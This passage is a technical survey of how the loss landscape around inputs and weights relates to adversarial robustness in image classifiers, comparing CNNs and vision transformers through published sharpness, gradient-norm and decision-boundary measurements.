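Flatness also does not reliably indicate that an answer is correct. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness at each step of a standard PGD attack. Sharpness rose until the network's answer changed, then fell to near zero while the loss kept climbing. They call the flat region past that point the "uncanny valley".

The closed form explains this pattern. For two classes, $2p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where both classes are equally likely, and it has the same value whether the network assigns 99.9% probability to the right class or the wrong one. An attack that changes a confident correct prediction into a confident error must therefore pass through this peak. The last layer's sharpness mainly indicates how far $p$ is from 0.5.

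Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) first described the pattern on the same four CNNs in the preprint *The Uncanny Valley*. On CIFAR-10, sharpness began to fall around the third attack step. On CIFAR-100, where the networks are less accurate, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in a flat one. They also tested three language models, Vicuna, LLaMA 2 and Guanaco. Some attacks showed the same pattern, although few reached a truly flat region, perhaps because attacks on text are weaker.

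Adversarial training moves the flat valley further from the clean image. In WideResNet-28-4 networks, sharpness fell later in the attack as the training budget increased. With the largest budgets, the attacked images tended to stay in sharp regions, so the loss around them was sharper even though the networks were more robust.

The measure did no better at identifying the robust network on clean images. When Walter and colleagues repeated the rescaling test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the flat regions around its test images were about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary network. But the trace of its last-layer Hessian was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute the higher trace mainly to the robust network's lower confidence.

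## Measurements of the loss around inputs

Theory allows the slope and curvature of the loss near test images to differ widely between trained architectures. To measure these differences, researchers have attacked trained networks and recorded the loss, computed gradients and Hessians at test images, and searched for the nearest decision boundary. Most of these studies use networks that other groups had already trained, so what the networks had in common varies from one comparison to the next.

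### How fast the loss rises under attack

In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared a transformer, ViT L-16, with a CNN, BiT-m r101x3, on 100 images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. BiT (Big Transfer) is a scaled-up ResNet with a different normalisation. Both networks classified all 100 images correctly before the attack. Paul and Chen ran PGD on each image and plotted the average loss against the number of attack steps. The loss rose much more slowly for ViT than for BiT, and they concluded that ViT has a smoother input landscape.

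The two networks were fairly well matched, though not in how they learned.

| | ViT L-16 | BiT-m r101x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 305 million | 388 million |
| Operations per image | 61.6 billion | 71.2 billion |
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.15% | 84.7% |
| Training data | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
| Optimiser | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | Yes | No |

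The perturbation budget was only 0.002 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values scaled from $-1$ to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.001, or about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round the perturbation away. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, about 16 times as large. Over such short distances, the slope probably accounts for most of the rise in loss, so the experiment reveals little about curvature or the distance to the decision boundary.

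The horizontal axis also needs careful interpretation because it counts attack steps rather than distance. Paul and Chen ran the attack using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, so a pixel value moving in a constant direction reaches the edge of the budget after about two steps. Later steps can raise the loss only by changing the direction in which individual pixel values move. If the loss climbs slowly at that stage, its slope may be gentle, or its gradient may be a poor guide to better perturbations.

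Confidence also affects the comparison, because the slope $J^\top(p - y)$ is gentler for a more confident network even if its logits respond to the pixels in the same way. Paul and Chen selected images that both networks classified correctly but did not match the networks for confidence. Their curves support only the claim that this ViT's loss rises more slowly than this BiT's very close to correctly classified images.

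They also perturbed 1,000 images with DeepFool, an attack that searches for a perturbation just large enough to change the network's answer, and split each perturbation into spatial frequencies. Perturbations for ViT B-16 covered almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and a smaller BiT were concentrated in the low frequencies. But when they displayed the PGD perturbations for the larger pair of networks, ViT's looked smoother than BiT's, which is hard to reconcile with more energy at high frequencies. The two observations came from different attacks and network sizes, so it is unclear whether the architectures differ in this way.

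A third test added patterns to 1,000 images, each with a single spatial frequency, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The median error rate was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT-m r101x3 and 7.6% for ViT L-16. ResNet-50 and BiT, which are 24 points apart, are both residual CNNs and differ mainly in size and training data. Paul and Chen suggest that BiT and ViT have low error rates because of their larger pretraining dataset and greater width. The 9-point gap between BiT and ViT may be due to architecture, but these patterns are fixed in advance and are a much weaker test than an attack.

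### Slopes of public models

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the slope of the loss directly in publicly available networks. They computed the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient, which is the relevant norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They also ran a 10-step PGD attack and averaged the norm separately over the images where the attack succeeded and those where it failed.

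| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Mean norm, all images | Images that withstood PGD | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.35% | 0.25% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.84% | 2.77% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-L | Standard | 86.13% | 2.07% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 39.98% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
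| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 59.25% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 61.33% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The mean norm is 53 times smaller after adversarial training for ResNet-50, 104 times smaller for Swin-B and 71 times smaller for Swin-L. Among networks trained the same way, the mean norms differ by a factor of at most 1.6 after standard training and 1.7 after adversarial training. ResNet-50 has a gentler slope than Swin-B after standard training but a steeper one after adversarial training. Swin-B and Swin-L, which share a design but differ in size, differ by as much as any two of the networks after standard training.

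If the norms refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, a linear loss would rise by about 47 for the standard ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255, and by about 0.9 for the adversarially trained one. For comparison, a rise of about 0.6 is enough to take a two-class network from 90% confidence in the right answer to an even split.

The table does not isolate the effect of architecture. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the two Swins came from different groups with different training recipes, as did the standard versions. All of them worked on ImageNet photographs, which removes one possible difference, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that slopes after ordinary training grow with the number of pixels. Because the recipes differ so much, even the ratio of 1.7 could be partly or wholly an effect of training.

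The last three columns show that the gap in mean slope between the adversarially trained networks is mostly due to a difference in how many images withstood PGD. The group means are consistent with the overall means only if "other images" includes those that the network misclassified before any attack. These other images make up 60% of the total for ResNet-50 but only 41% for Swin-B. Within each group, the two networks have similar slopes. The mean for images that withstood PGD is 11.8 for ResNet-50 and 11.0 for Swin-B, and the mean for the other images is 86.8 and 75.9. If ResNet-50 had withstood PGD on as many images as Swin-B, with its group means unchanged, its overall mean would have been 42 instead of 57, which would close about three quarters of the gap.

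On a misclassified image, $p - y$ is large, so the loss gradient is large even when the Jacobian is modest. Clean errors therefore raise the mean gradient norm. Without any attack, ResNet-50 misclassified 36% of the images and Swin-B misclassified 23%. The difference in mean norm between these two networks mostly reflects how many images each classifies correctly, with or without an attack. It is weak evidence for a difference in geometry that would explain their robustness.

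A very small norm can be misleading in another way. On the standard ResNet-50, PGD failed on 0.25% of the images (about 25 of the 10,000). Their mean norm was 0.03, around a hundred-thousandth of the norm on the other images. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%. The network was most likely so confident on these images that PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

The input gradients of standard networks look like noise, while those of robust networks follow the edges of objects in the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues find that the gradients of robust networks look alike across architectures. Adversarial training appears to make a CNN and a transformer more similar both in how sensitive their loss is and in which parts of the image it is sensitive to.

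To first order, the loss under attack is the clean loss plus the perturbation budget times the gradient norm, so adversarial training penalises the norm directly and would be expected to lower it. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) makes this point for $\ell_2$ perturbations, where the reduction happens "by design". Low norms are therefore a poor independent explanation of why adversarial training works. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training networks with a penalty on the norm itself.

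### Curvature and the loss under attack

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian rises and falls with the loss under attack. They needed many networks with about the same clean loss but different robustness, and they found them by joining two trained VGG networks with a curve through weight space:

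$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\, \theta + t^2\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two networks. Zhao and colleagues trained the bend $\theta$ so that the clean loss stayed low all along the curve, so every value of $t$ gives a working network with the same architecture. They picked nine of these networks, from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.9$, and attacked each on the whole CIFAR-10 test set using 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They found the largest eigenvalue by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature.

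They did this for three pairs of networks: both with standard training, both with adversarial training, and one of each. The clean loss stayed nearly flat along the curves, except in the mixed pair, where it drifted towards the higher loss of the adversarially trained network. The loss under attack rose to a peak between the two networks, and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian correlated strongly with it in all three pairs. Two pairs on CIFAR-100 gave a similar result. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the eigenvalue did not necessarily correlate well with the error rate under attack. Unlike the error rate, the loss depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers.

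A high correlation of this kind does not show that curvature is responsible for the higher loss. In a ReLU network with two classes, let $m$ be the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong class, and $p$ the probability of the right class. Away from the kinks,

$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\| = (1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|^2.$$

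At a given confidence, the eigenvalue is the squared slope times a constant. If the logits become twice as sensitive to the pixels, the slope doubles, the eigenvalue quadruples, and the loss under attack rises even if curvature contributes little to it. With ten classes the relation is looser, but both quantities still depend on the Jacobian.

Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that the loss under attack should vary with the eigenvalue. The proof requires the size of the gradient to be constant along the curve, so that only the curvature can change. They deduce that the gradient's size is constant from the assumption that the clean loss is constant along the curve. This deduction is valid only if the loss is constant at every point near the image as well as at the image itself, but then the second derivatives would also be constant and the eigenvalue could not change. The proof also assumes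 that the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. That holds exactly in the two-class formula above, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the alignment was usually strong.

The correlation still usefully describes networks that share an architecture, but it does not justify ranking a VGG against a ViT by their largest eigenvalues. This is because ReLU and GELU affect a pointwise Hessian differently, and the eigenvalue also varies with confidence, which differs between training recipes.

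Pictures of the landscape have a similar weakness, because they depend on the direction in which the loss is plotted. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, found a flatter input landscape for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. They also plotted a different loss, which measures how far the network's saliency map (a picture of the pixels that mattered for its answer) is from a target map. Stronger adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 35%, but the plots showed no change in the flatness of this second landscape. This is weak evidence that the landscape stayed the same, because they plotted it along random directions, which may largely miss the few directions in which the surface bends sharply.

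### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary avoids the problem of confidence altogether, because multiplying all logits by a constant leaves it where it is. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured how far away it is and how much it bends. For each image they look for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. The $m$-th search solves

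$$\min_{\delta_m} \; \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}(x + \delta_m)} + a\,\|\delta_m\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_k^\top \delta_m = 0 \;\text{ for all } k < m,$$

with the further conditions that the network misclassifies $x + \delta_m$ and that all pixel values stay in the valid range. The first term rewards a high loss and the second a short perturbation, and a binary search sets the weight $a$. Each search is only approximate, so the lengths it finds are upper bounds on the true distances.

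They ran this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and found 50 such directions for every image. If the boundaries were flat, there could be at most nine. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Each flat boundary therefore allows only one such direction, and with ten classes, an image has at most nine boundaries between its own class and the others. Unless the searches missed the nearest points by a wide margin, the boundaries must curve around the image.

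The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when the attacker can perturb the input only along the first direction, or only along the tenth, up to a given $\ell_2$ length.

| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
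| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions fools the standard network on every image. The adversarially trained network, which was trained on perturbations of this size, withstands them along the first direction on most images and along the tenth on nearly all. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the ones they had found and saw the distance to the boundary grow smoothly. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples do not sit in isolated pockets or behind thin spikes in the boundary. The sample leaves out directions in which the boundary lies outside the valid pixel range. These could make up as much as 60% of the directions for the standard network, and probably include many in which the boundary is farther away.

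To measure the bending, let $F = z_i - z_j$ be the difference between the logit of the right class and that of a wrong class. The boundary between the two classes is the set of points where $F = 0$. Its curvature along a unit vector $v$ that lies in the boundary's surface is

$$c(v) = -\,\frac{v^\top \nabla_x^2 F\; v}{\|\nabla_x F\|}.$$

A positive $c(v)$ means the boundary bends towards the image, and a negative one means it bends away. The *principal curvatures* are the values of $c$ along a set of perpendicular directions that includes those where $c$ is largest and smallest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Multiplying the last layer by 50, as Walter and colleagues did to flatten the loss, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of $c(v)$ by 50 and so leaves it unchanged.

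The formula uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained versions with ELU, a smoother activation, for the curvature analysis, and they report that the change had little effect on accuracy. They measured curvature on 50 images and found curvatures of both signs at each boundary point. The curvature was much stronger within the span of the adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, most of all in the adversarial directions.

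They then repeated the analysis on WideResNet-70-16, a much larger residual CNN. With standard training, the two networks had almost the same boundary distances. With adversarial training, the boundary was further away for the WideResNet, as expected from its higher robust accuracy. However, the two adversarially trained networks were trained by different groups with different settings. They based their conclusion that training matters far more than architecture on this comparison.

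The conclusion seems right for these two networks, but both are residual CNNs built from the same kind of block, which makes them among the most similar architectures one could compare. The comparison also uses only one small dataset and one training run per network. A transformer's boundaries might still bend differently, since its attention layers add curvature.

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues include transformers in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (2023), but they don't measure the loss. They feed a network the successive frames of a video, record the output of its second-to-last layer for each frame, and compute the angle between one change in that output and the next. If the output moves in a straight line, the angle is 0 degrees, and a large average angle means a winding path. Standard image classifiers, both CNNs and the standard ViT, turned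 the videos into more winding paths than the raw pixels follow. Every adversarially trained classifier produced straighter paths than its standard counterpart. Most also produced straighter paths than the pixels, but networks built to withstand blur, noise and similar corruptions did not.

Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths also had higher accuracy under a strong gradient attack. This is indirect evidence about the loss, because video frames differ by far more than a perturbation budget allows, and in directions that no attacker chose. Still, it makes it less likely that training outweighs architecture only in residual CNNs.

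## Measurements of the loss around the weights

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its weight landscape has about 11 million dimensions, and any drawing of it is a thin slice. The usual slice is a plane through the trained weights $\theta^*$. One picks two random directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ in weight space and plots

$$f(a, b) = G(\theta^* + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2).$$

A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. Researchers can assess sharpness by plotting the loss around the weights or by computing the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Both methods depend on the scale of the weights, because a step of length 1 is a much larger relative change for a network with small weights than for one with large weights.

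### Same function, different sharpness

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let its output be $v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$, and train it on one example, with input 1, target 1 and loss $\tfrac12(\text{output} - 1)^2$. Any positive $u$ and $v$ with $uv = 1$ bring the loss to zero, and all these solutions give the same output for every input. The weight Hessian at such a solution is

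$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue is $u^2 + v^2$.

| $u$ | $v$ | Largest eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to $v$ | Loss after raising $v$ by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The second and third networks are 50 times as sharp as the first, measured by the largest eigenvalue, although all three compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues show that, for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$ turns the Hessian $H$ into $DHD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $1/\alpha$ for each first-layer weight and $\alpha$ for each second-layer weight.

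Measuring the size of the flat region instead of its curvature does not help. This size can be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a small margin of its value there. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network with non-zero layers, so it cannot rank minima by flatness. In the two-weight example, the region follows the curve $uv = 1$ forever in both directions.

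The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to make the step proportional to the weight. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, turned this idea into *filter normalisation*. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel, or one neuron in a fully connected layer. They draw a random direction $d$ and then rescale each of its filters to the length of the corresponding filter in the network:

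$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\, \|\theta_{i,j}\|,$$

where $i$ is the layer and $j$ the filter. If someone multiplies a filter by 10, the steps along that filter also become ten times as long, and the plot stays the same.

Plots without this correction can mislead badly, as Li and colleagues showed with a nine-layer VGG. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images and again in batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution sharp. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every update, the large-batch solution looked flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times.

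The reversal came from the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more. But the network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to unit variance, so the size of the weights did not affect its output. With filter normalisation, the large-batch solutions, which had higher test error, looked slightly sharper.

### Removing the shortcut connections

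Li and colleagues then used normalised plots to compare architectures. They trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, along with copies without the shortcut connections. As the networks without shortcuts got deeper, their loss landscapes went from nearly convex to chaotic, they generalised worse, and eventually they became untrainable. Shortcuts prevented the chaotic landscape and led to flatter minima.

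Training differed slightly between the networks, since the deeper ones without shortcuts needed a starting learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The plots show the clean loss of conventionally trained networks, and the study involved no adversarial attacks. It helps explain why very deep networks need shortcuts to train, but it is only a historical starting point for studying robustness.

### What the attack adds to the landscape

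For the attacked version of the landscape, Yamada and colleagues use the same kind of normalised slice but rerun the attack at every point on it. This matters because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. In a linear two-class model, an $\ell_2$ attacker with budget $\epsilon$ turns the loss on one example into

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top x + \epsilon \|w\|}\right), \qquad y = \pm 1.$$

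Differentiating this twice with respect to the weights gives, among other terms,

$$(1 - p)\, \frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|} \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right class under attack. The term describes how the loss curves when the weights change direction and the attacker's perturbation turns to follow them. It is missing from the clean loss, and also from the loss on a fixed set of perturbed images. For a given $p$ and $\|w\|$, it grows in proportion to the budget.

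Yamada and colleagues' sharpening proof covers the extreme case in which the perturbation cancels the entire input, so $p$ is one half and only this term remains. The formula makes it more plausible that their result extends to ordinary budgets, although $p$ and $\|w\|$ also change with the budget during training. They also prove that uniform random noise has no comparable effect. The curvature of a model trained on such noise goes to zero as the loss on every example approaches its minimum.

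In non-linear networks, the worst perturbation can also jump as the weights change. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with a single weight $\theta$, the input 1 and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. With a perturbation budget of 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when $\theta$ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative, so the slope of the loss under attack jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at $\theta = 0$. With a budget of 1.2, the slope jumps from $-0.1$ to 1.1, so the minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the model gives the same output for every input. They prove that the minimum for any linear classifier is such a constant model when the budget is large enough.

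For a network whose clean loss is smooth, let $g_\epsilon(\theta)$ be the weight gradient of the attacked loss. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the weights satisfy

$$\|g_\epsilon(\theta) - g_\epsilon(\theta')\| \le C_w\, \|\theta - \theta'\| + 2\, C_x\, \epsilon.$$

The constants $C_w$ and $C_x$ limit how fast the weight gradient of the clean loss changes with the weights and with the input. The last term does not shrink as $\theta$ and $\theta'$ move closer together, so the attacked landscape can have kinks even when the clean one has none. Larger budgets allow sharper kinks.

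### Sharpness after adversarial training

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the attacked loss for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different attack budgets. The eigenvalues grew consistently with the budget, even after they corrected for the typical size of the loss at each budget. However, they measured each network on the loss surface for its own training budget. A larger budget adds curvature to the surface even if the weights stay the same, so the growth does not show how much the trained weights contributed.

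The weight gradients at the end of training also increased with the budget, whereas after ordinary training they were close to zero. The adversarially trained networks had not reached a minimum, so their Hessians describe only part of how the loss changes around them.

In another test, they moved the weights of a trained network a short way in opposite directions along a line and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two ends. Along a random line, the error under attack did not change and the perturbations stayed similar, whereas along the sharpest direction the error rose steeply and the perturbations became very different. As in the input landscape, a random direction has almost no component along the few sharp ones. This is relevant to every plot drawn along random directions, including filter-normalised plots, although their steps are longer than the ones in this test.

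*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) extends the result to sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. For PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalues again grew with the attack budget. Even with a budget of one pixel, they were larger than for networks trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks at the usual budgets. The training methods also differed between these attacks, so the gap is not purely an effect of the norm. Still, it suggests that the sharpness of a single architecture can vary widely with the attack used in training.

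Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, had instead expected training on adversarial examples to flatten the landscape, reasoning that it is a form of regularisation. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 until it converged, then fine-tuned copies on both original and adversarial images. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used stAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table lists the networks from the smoothest normalised plot to the roughest. The last column gives the average structural difference between the perturbed images and the originals, where 0 means identical.

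| Fine-tuned on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference from originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial images | 92.64% | 16.88% | 0.0% | – |
| stAdv images | 91.05% | 55.84% | 52.98% | 0.003 |
| PGD images | 87.34% | 60.52% | 51.20% | 0.008 |
| FGSM images | 90.11% | 75.23% | 12.11% | 0.049 |

The network with the smoothest landscape had no robustness to PGD, but among the three fine-tuned networks, the roughest was by far the least robust to it. Prabhu and colleagues point out that the order of roughness matches how much the perturbations altered the images. This fits the finding that larger budgets go with sharper landscapes, since the FGSM budget was 8/255 and the PGD budget only 1/255.

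This procedure was much weaker than standard adversarial training. Prabhu and colleagues made one adversarial copy of each training image and never updated it, so the network could memorise the perturbations. They also warn that starting from an already trained network may itself lead to a sharper minimum. The results of Yamada and colleagues and of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues are better evidence that adversarial training sharpens the weight landscape, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 used the same architecture, ResNet-18.

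### Residual networks and transformers

There is much less evidence on whether other architectures respond in the same way. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) compared networks after standard training. ViT and MLP-Mixer ended up in sharper regions than ResNet, according to the summary in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Like ViT, MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, but it relates them by fully connected layers with fixed weights instead of attention.

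Liu, Tang and colleagues drew filter-normalised plots for a ResNet and a PVTv2, each after standard training and after adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. After standard training, the PVTv2 was sharper, in line with the earlier result. Adversarial training made the ResNet sharper and the PVTv2 flatter. If this reversal is general, the sharpening found in ResNets depends on the architecture as well as on adversarial training.

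The evidence for the reversal comes from plots of two architectures, drawn along random directions. The description of the plots mentions only cross-entropy loss and does not specify whether the images were clean or attacked. If they were clean, the plots would not include the curvature that comes from the attacker's response.

Underfitting could also have flattened PVTv2's loss landscape. Its clean accuracy fell from 88% to 76% with adversarial training, while ResNet's fell from 96% to 88%. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the network with the flattest landscape had been stopped early in training and fitted its training images poorly. Measuring the training loss and the largest eigenvalues over several training runs of each network would help show whether the same is true of PVTv2.

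Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that the plots partly explain why PVTv2, whose loss was flatter, was more robust when they counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. ResNet was more accurate under the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone, the kind both networks had trained on, so PVTv2 was more robust only when the test included attacks it had not seen in training.

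### Can sharpness rank architectures?

Filter normalisation removes the effect of rescaling individual filters, and relative sharpness removes the effect of rescaling whole layers. Neither corrects for confidence, which may differ between architectures. Depth also makes architectures harder to compare, because a slice that changes every filter by 10% disturbs the signal 18 times in an 18-layer network and 110 times in a 110-layer one.

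Transformers have an additional symmetry that filter normalisation does not handle. Li and colleagues note that the rescaling problem they address applies only to ReLU networks, and most vision transformers use GELU. Attention, however, compares patches using the product of two weight matrices, called queries and keys, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. With two query columns $q_1, q_2$ and two key columns $k_1, k_2$, the comparison depends only on

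$$q_1 k_1^\top + q_2 k_2^\top = q_1 (k_1 - c\,k_2)^\top + (q_2 + c\,q_1)\, k_2^\top$$

for any number $c$. Replacing $k_1$ by $k_1 - c\,k_2$ and $q_2$ by $q_2 + c\,q_1$ leaves the network's function unchanged. If $c$ is large, both new columns are very long. Filter normalisation then takes very long steps along them, and the loss rises faster. The same transformer can therefore look arbitrarily sharp even in a normalised plot. ReLU layers do not allow this, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and mixing two neurons changes the function. Weight decay discourages such long columns, so the effect on trained transformers may be small.

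A measure that corrects for every such symmetry might still not predict anything useful. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling predict how well networks generalise to new data. Sharpness and generalisation were clearly correlated in some narrow settings, such as ResNets on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of data augmentations, but sharpness was not a good indicator when all the models were compared jointly. The correlation was also much lower for vision transformers, even among models that shared the same augmentations. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that any link depends on the data, the model family and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

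This study concerns generalisation broadly, and robustness could behave differently. However, part of the link that Stutz and colleagues found between flatness and robustness may come from how they measured it, because they plotted the flatness of the attacked loss against the loss on PGD examples. Larger logits raise the loss on images that the network misclassifies under attack and also make that loss more sensitive to the weights. Stutz and colleagues also compared training recipes, which is a narrower task than ranking a CNN against a transformer.

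An experiment by Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Efficiency*, allows a rough test of both uses. They asked whether more efficient training makes networks easier to attack. They trained ResNet-18 and Swin without adversarial examples, in pairs with nearly equal clean accuracy. One comparison was between training on a small set of the most informative images and training on a larger set of the least informative ones. The other was between fine-tuning a pretrained network on a little data and training from scratch on more. They measured sharpness as the rise in test loss under the worst small change to the weights that gradient ascent could find. They measured robustness as the number of successive PGD steps through which the network still classified an image correctly. The table gives their averages on CIFAR-10.

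| Training | Sharpness, ResNet-18 | PGD steps, ResNet-18 | Sharpness, Swin | PGD steps, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set, least informative images | 0.0410 | 3.85 | 0.0170 | 0.70 |
| Smaller set, most informative images | 0.0591 | 1.33 | 0.0189 | 0.18 |
| From scratch | 0.0311 | 3.58 | 0.0010 | 3.22 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 0.1332 | 1.00 | 0.0373 | 0.11 |

Within each architecture, the sharper network of each pair withstood fewer steps. This held for all eight pairs, including those for ResNet-18 on two other datasets. Between architectures, the relation reverses. Swin is flatter than ResNet-18 in all four rows but less robust, withstanding fewer steps in each.

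The comparison between architectures is informal, because Liu, Sakuma and colleagues designed the experiment to compare training methods. Unless the limit on the weight change scales with the size of the weights, the sharpness values for the two architectures are not on the same scale. Clean accuracy also differed, at 48% for ResNet-18 and 37% for Swin in the first row. Swin's lower accuracy probably reduces its average number of steps, because an image misclassified from the start would add none. But scaling ResNet-18's 3.85 steps down in proportion to Swin's accuracy still gives about 3.0, more than four times Swin's 0.70.

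## Experiments that change one part of the network

Swin and ResNet-18 differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Swapping one component while keeping the training recipe the same can give much better evidence of that component's effect. The activation function is the easiest component to swap because the connections between layers and the number of weights stay unchanged.

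### Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet against single-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 and tested them with 200-step PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a rounded ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. Every smooth activation tested improved robust accuracy over ReLU by at least 5.7 points.

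They suspected that ReLU's kink was to blame. Its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a gradient computed on one side is a poor guide to the other. To test whether the kink matters more for building the perturbations or for updating the weights, they kept ReLU but replaced its derivative during training with that of a smooth approximation, parametric softplus.

| Where training used the smooth derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
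|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Building perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
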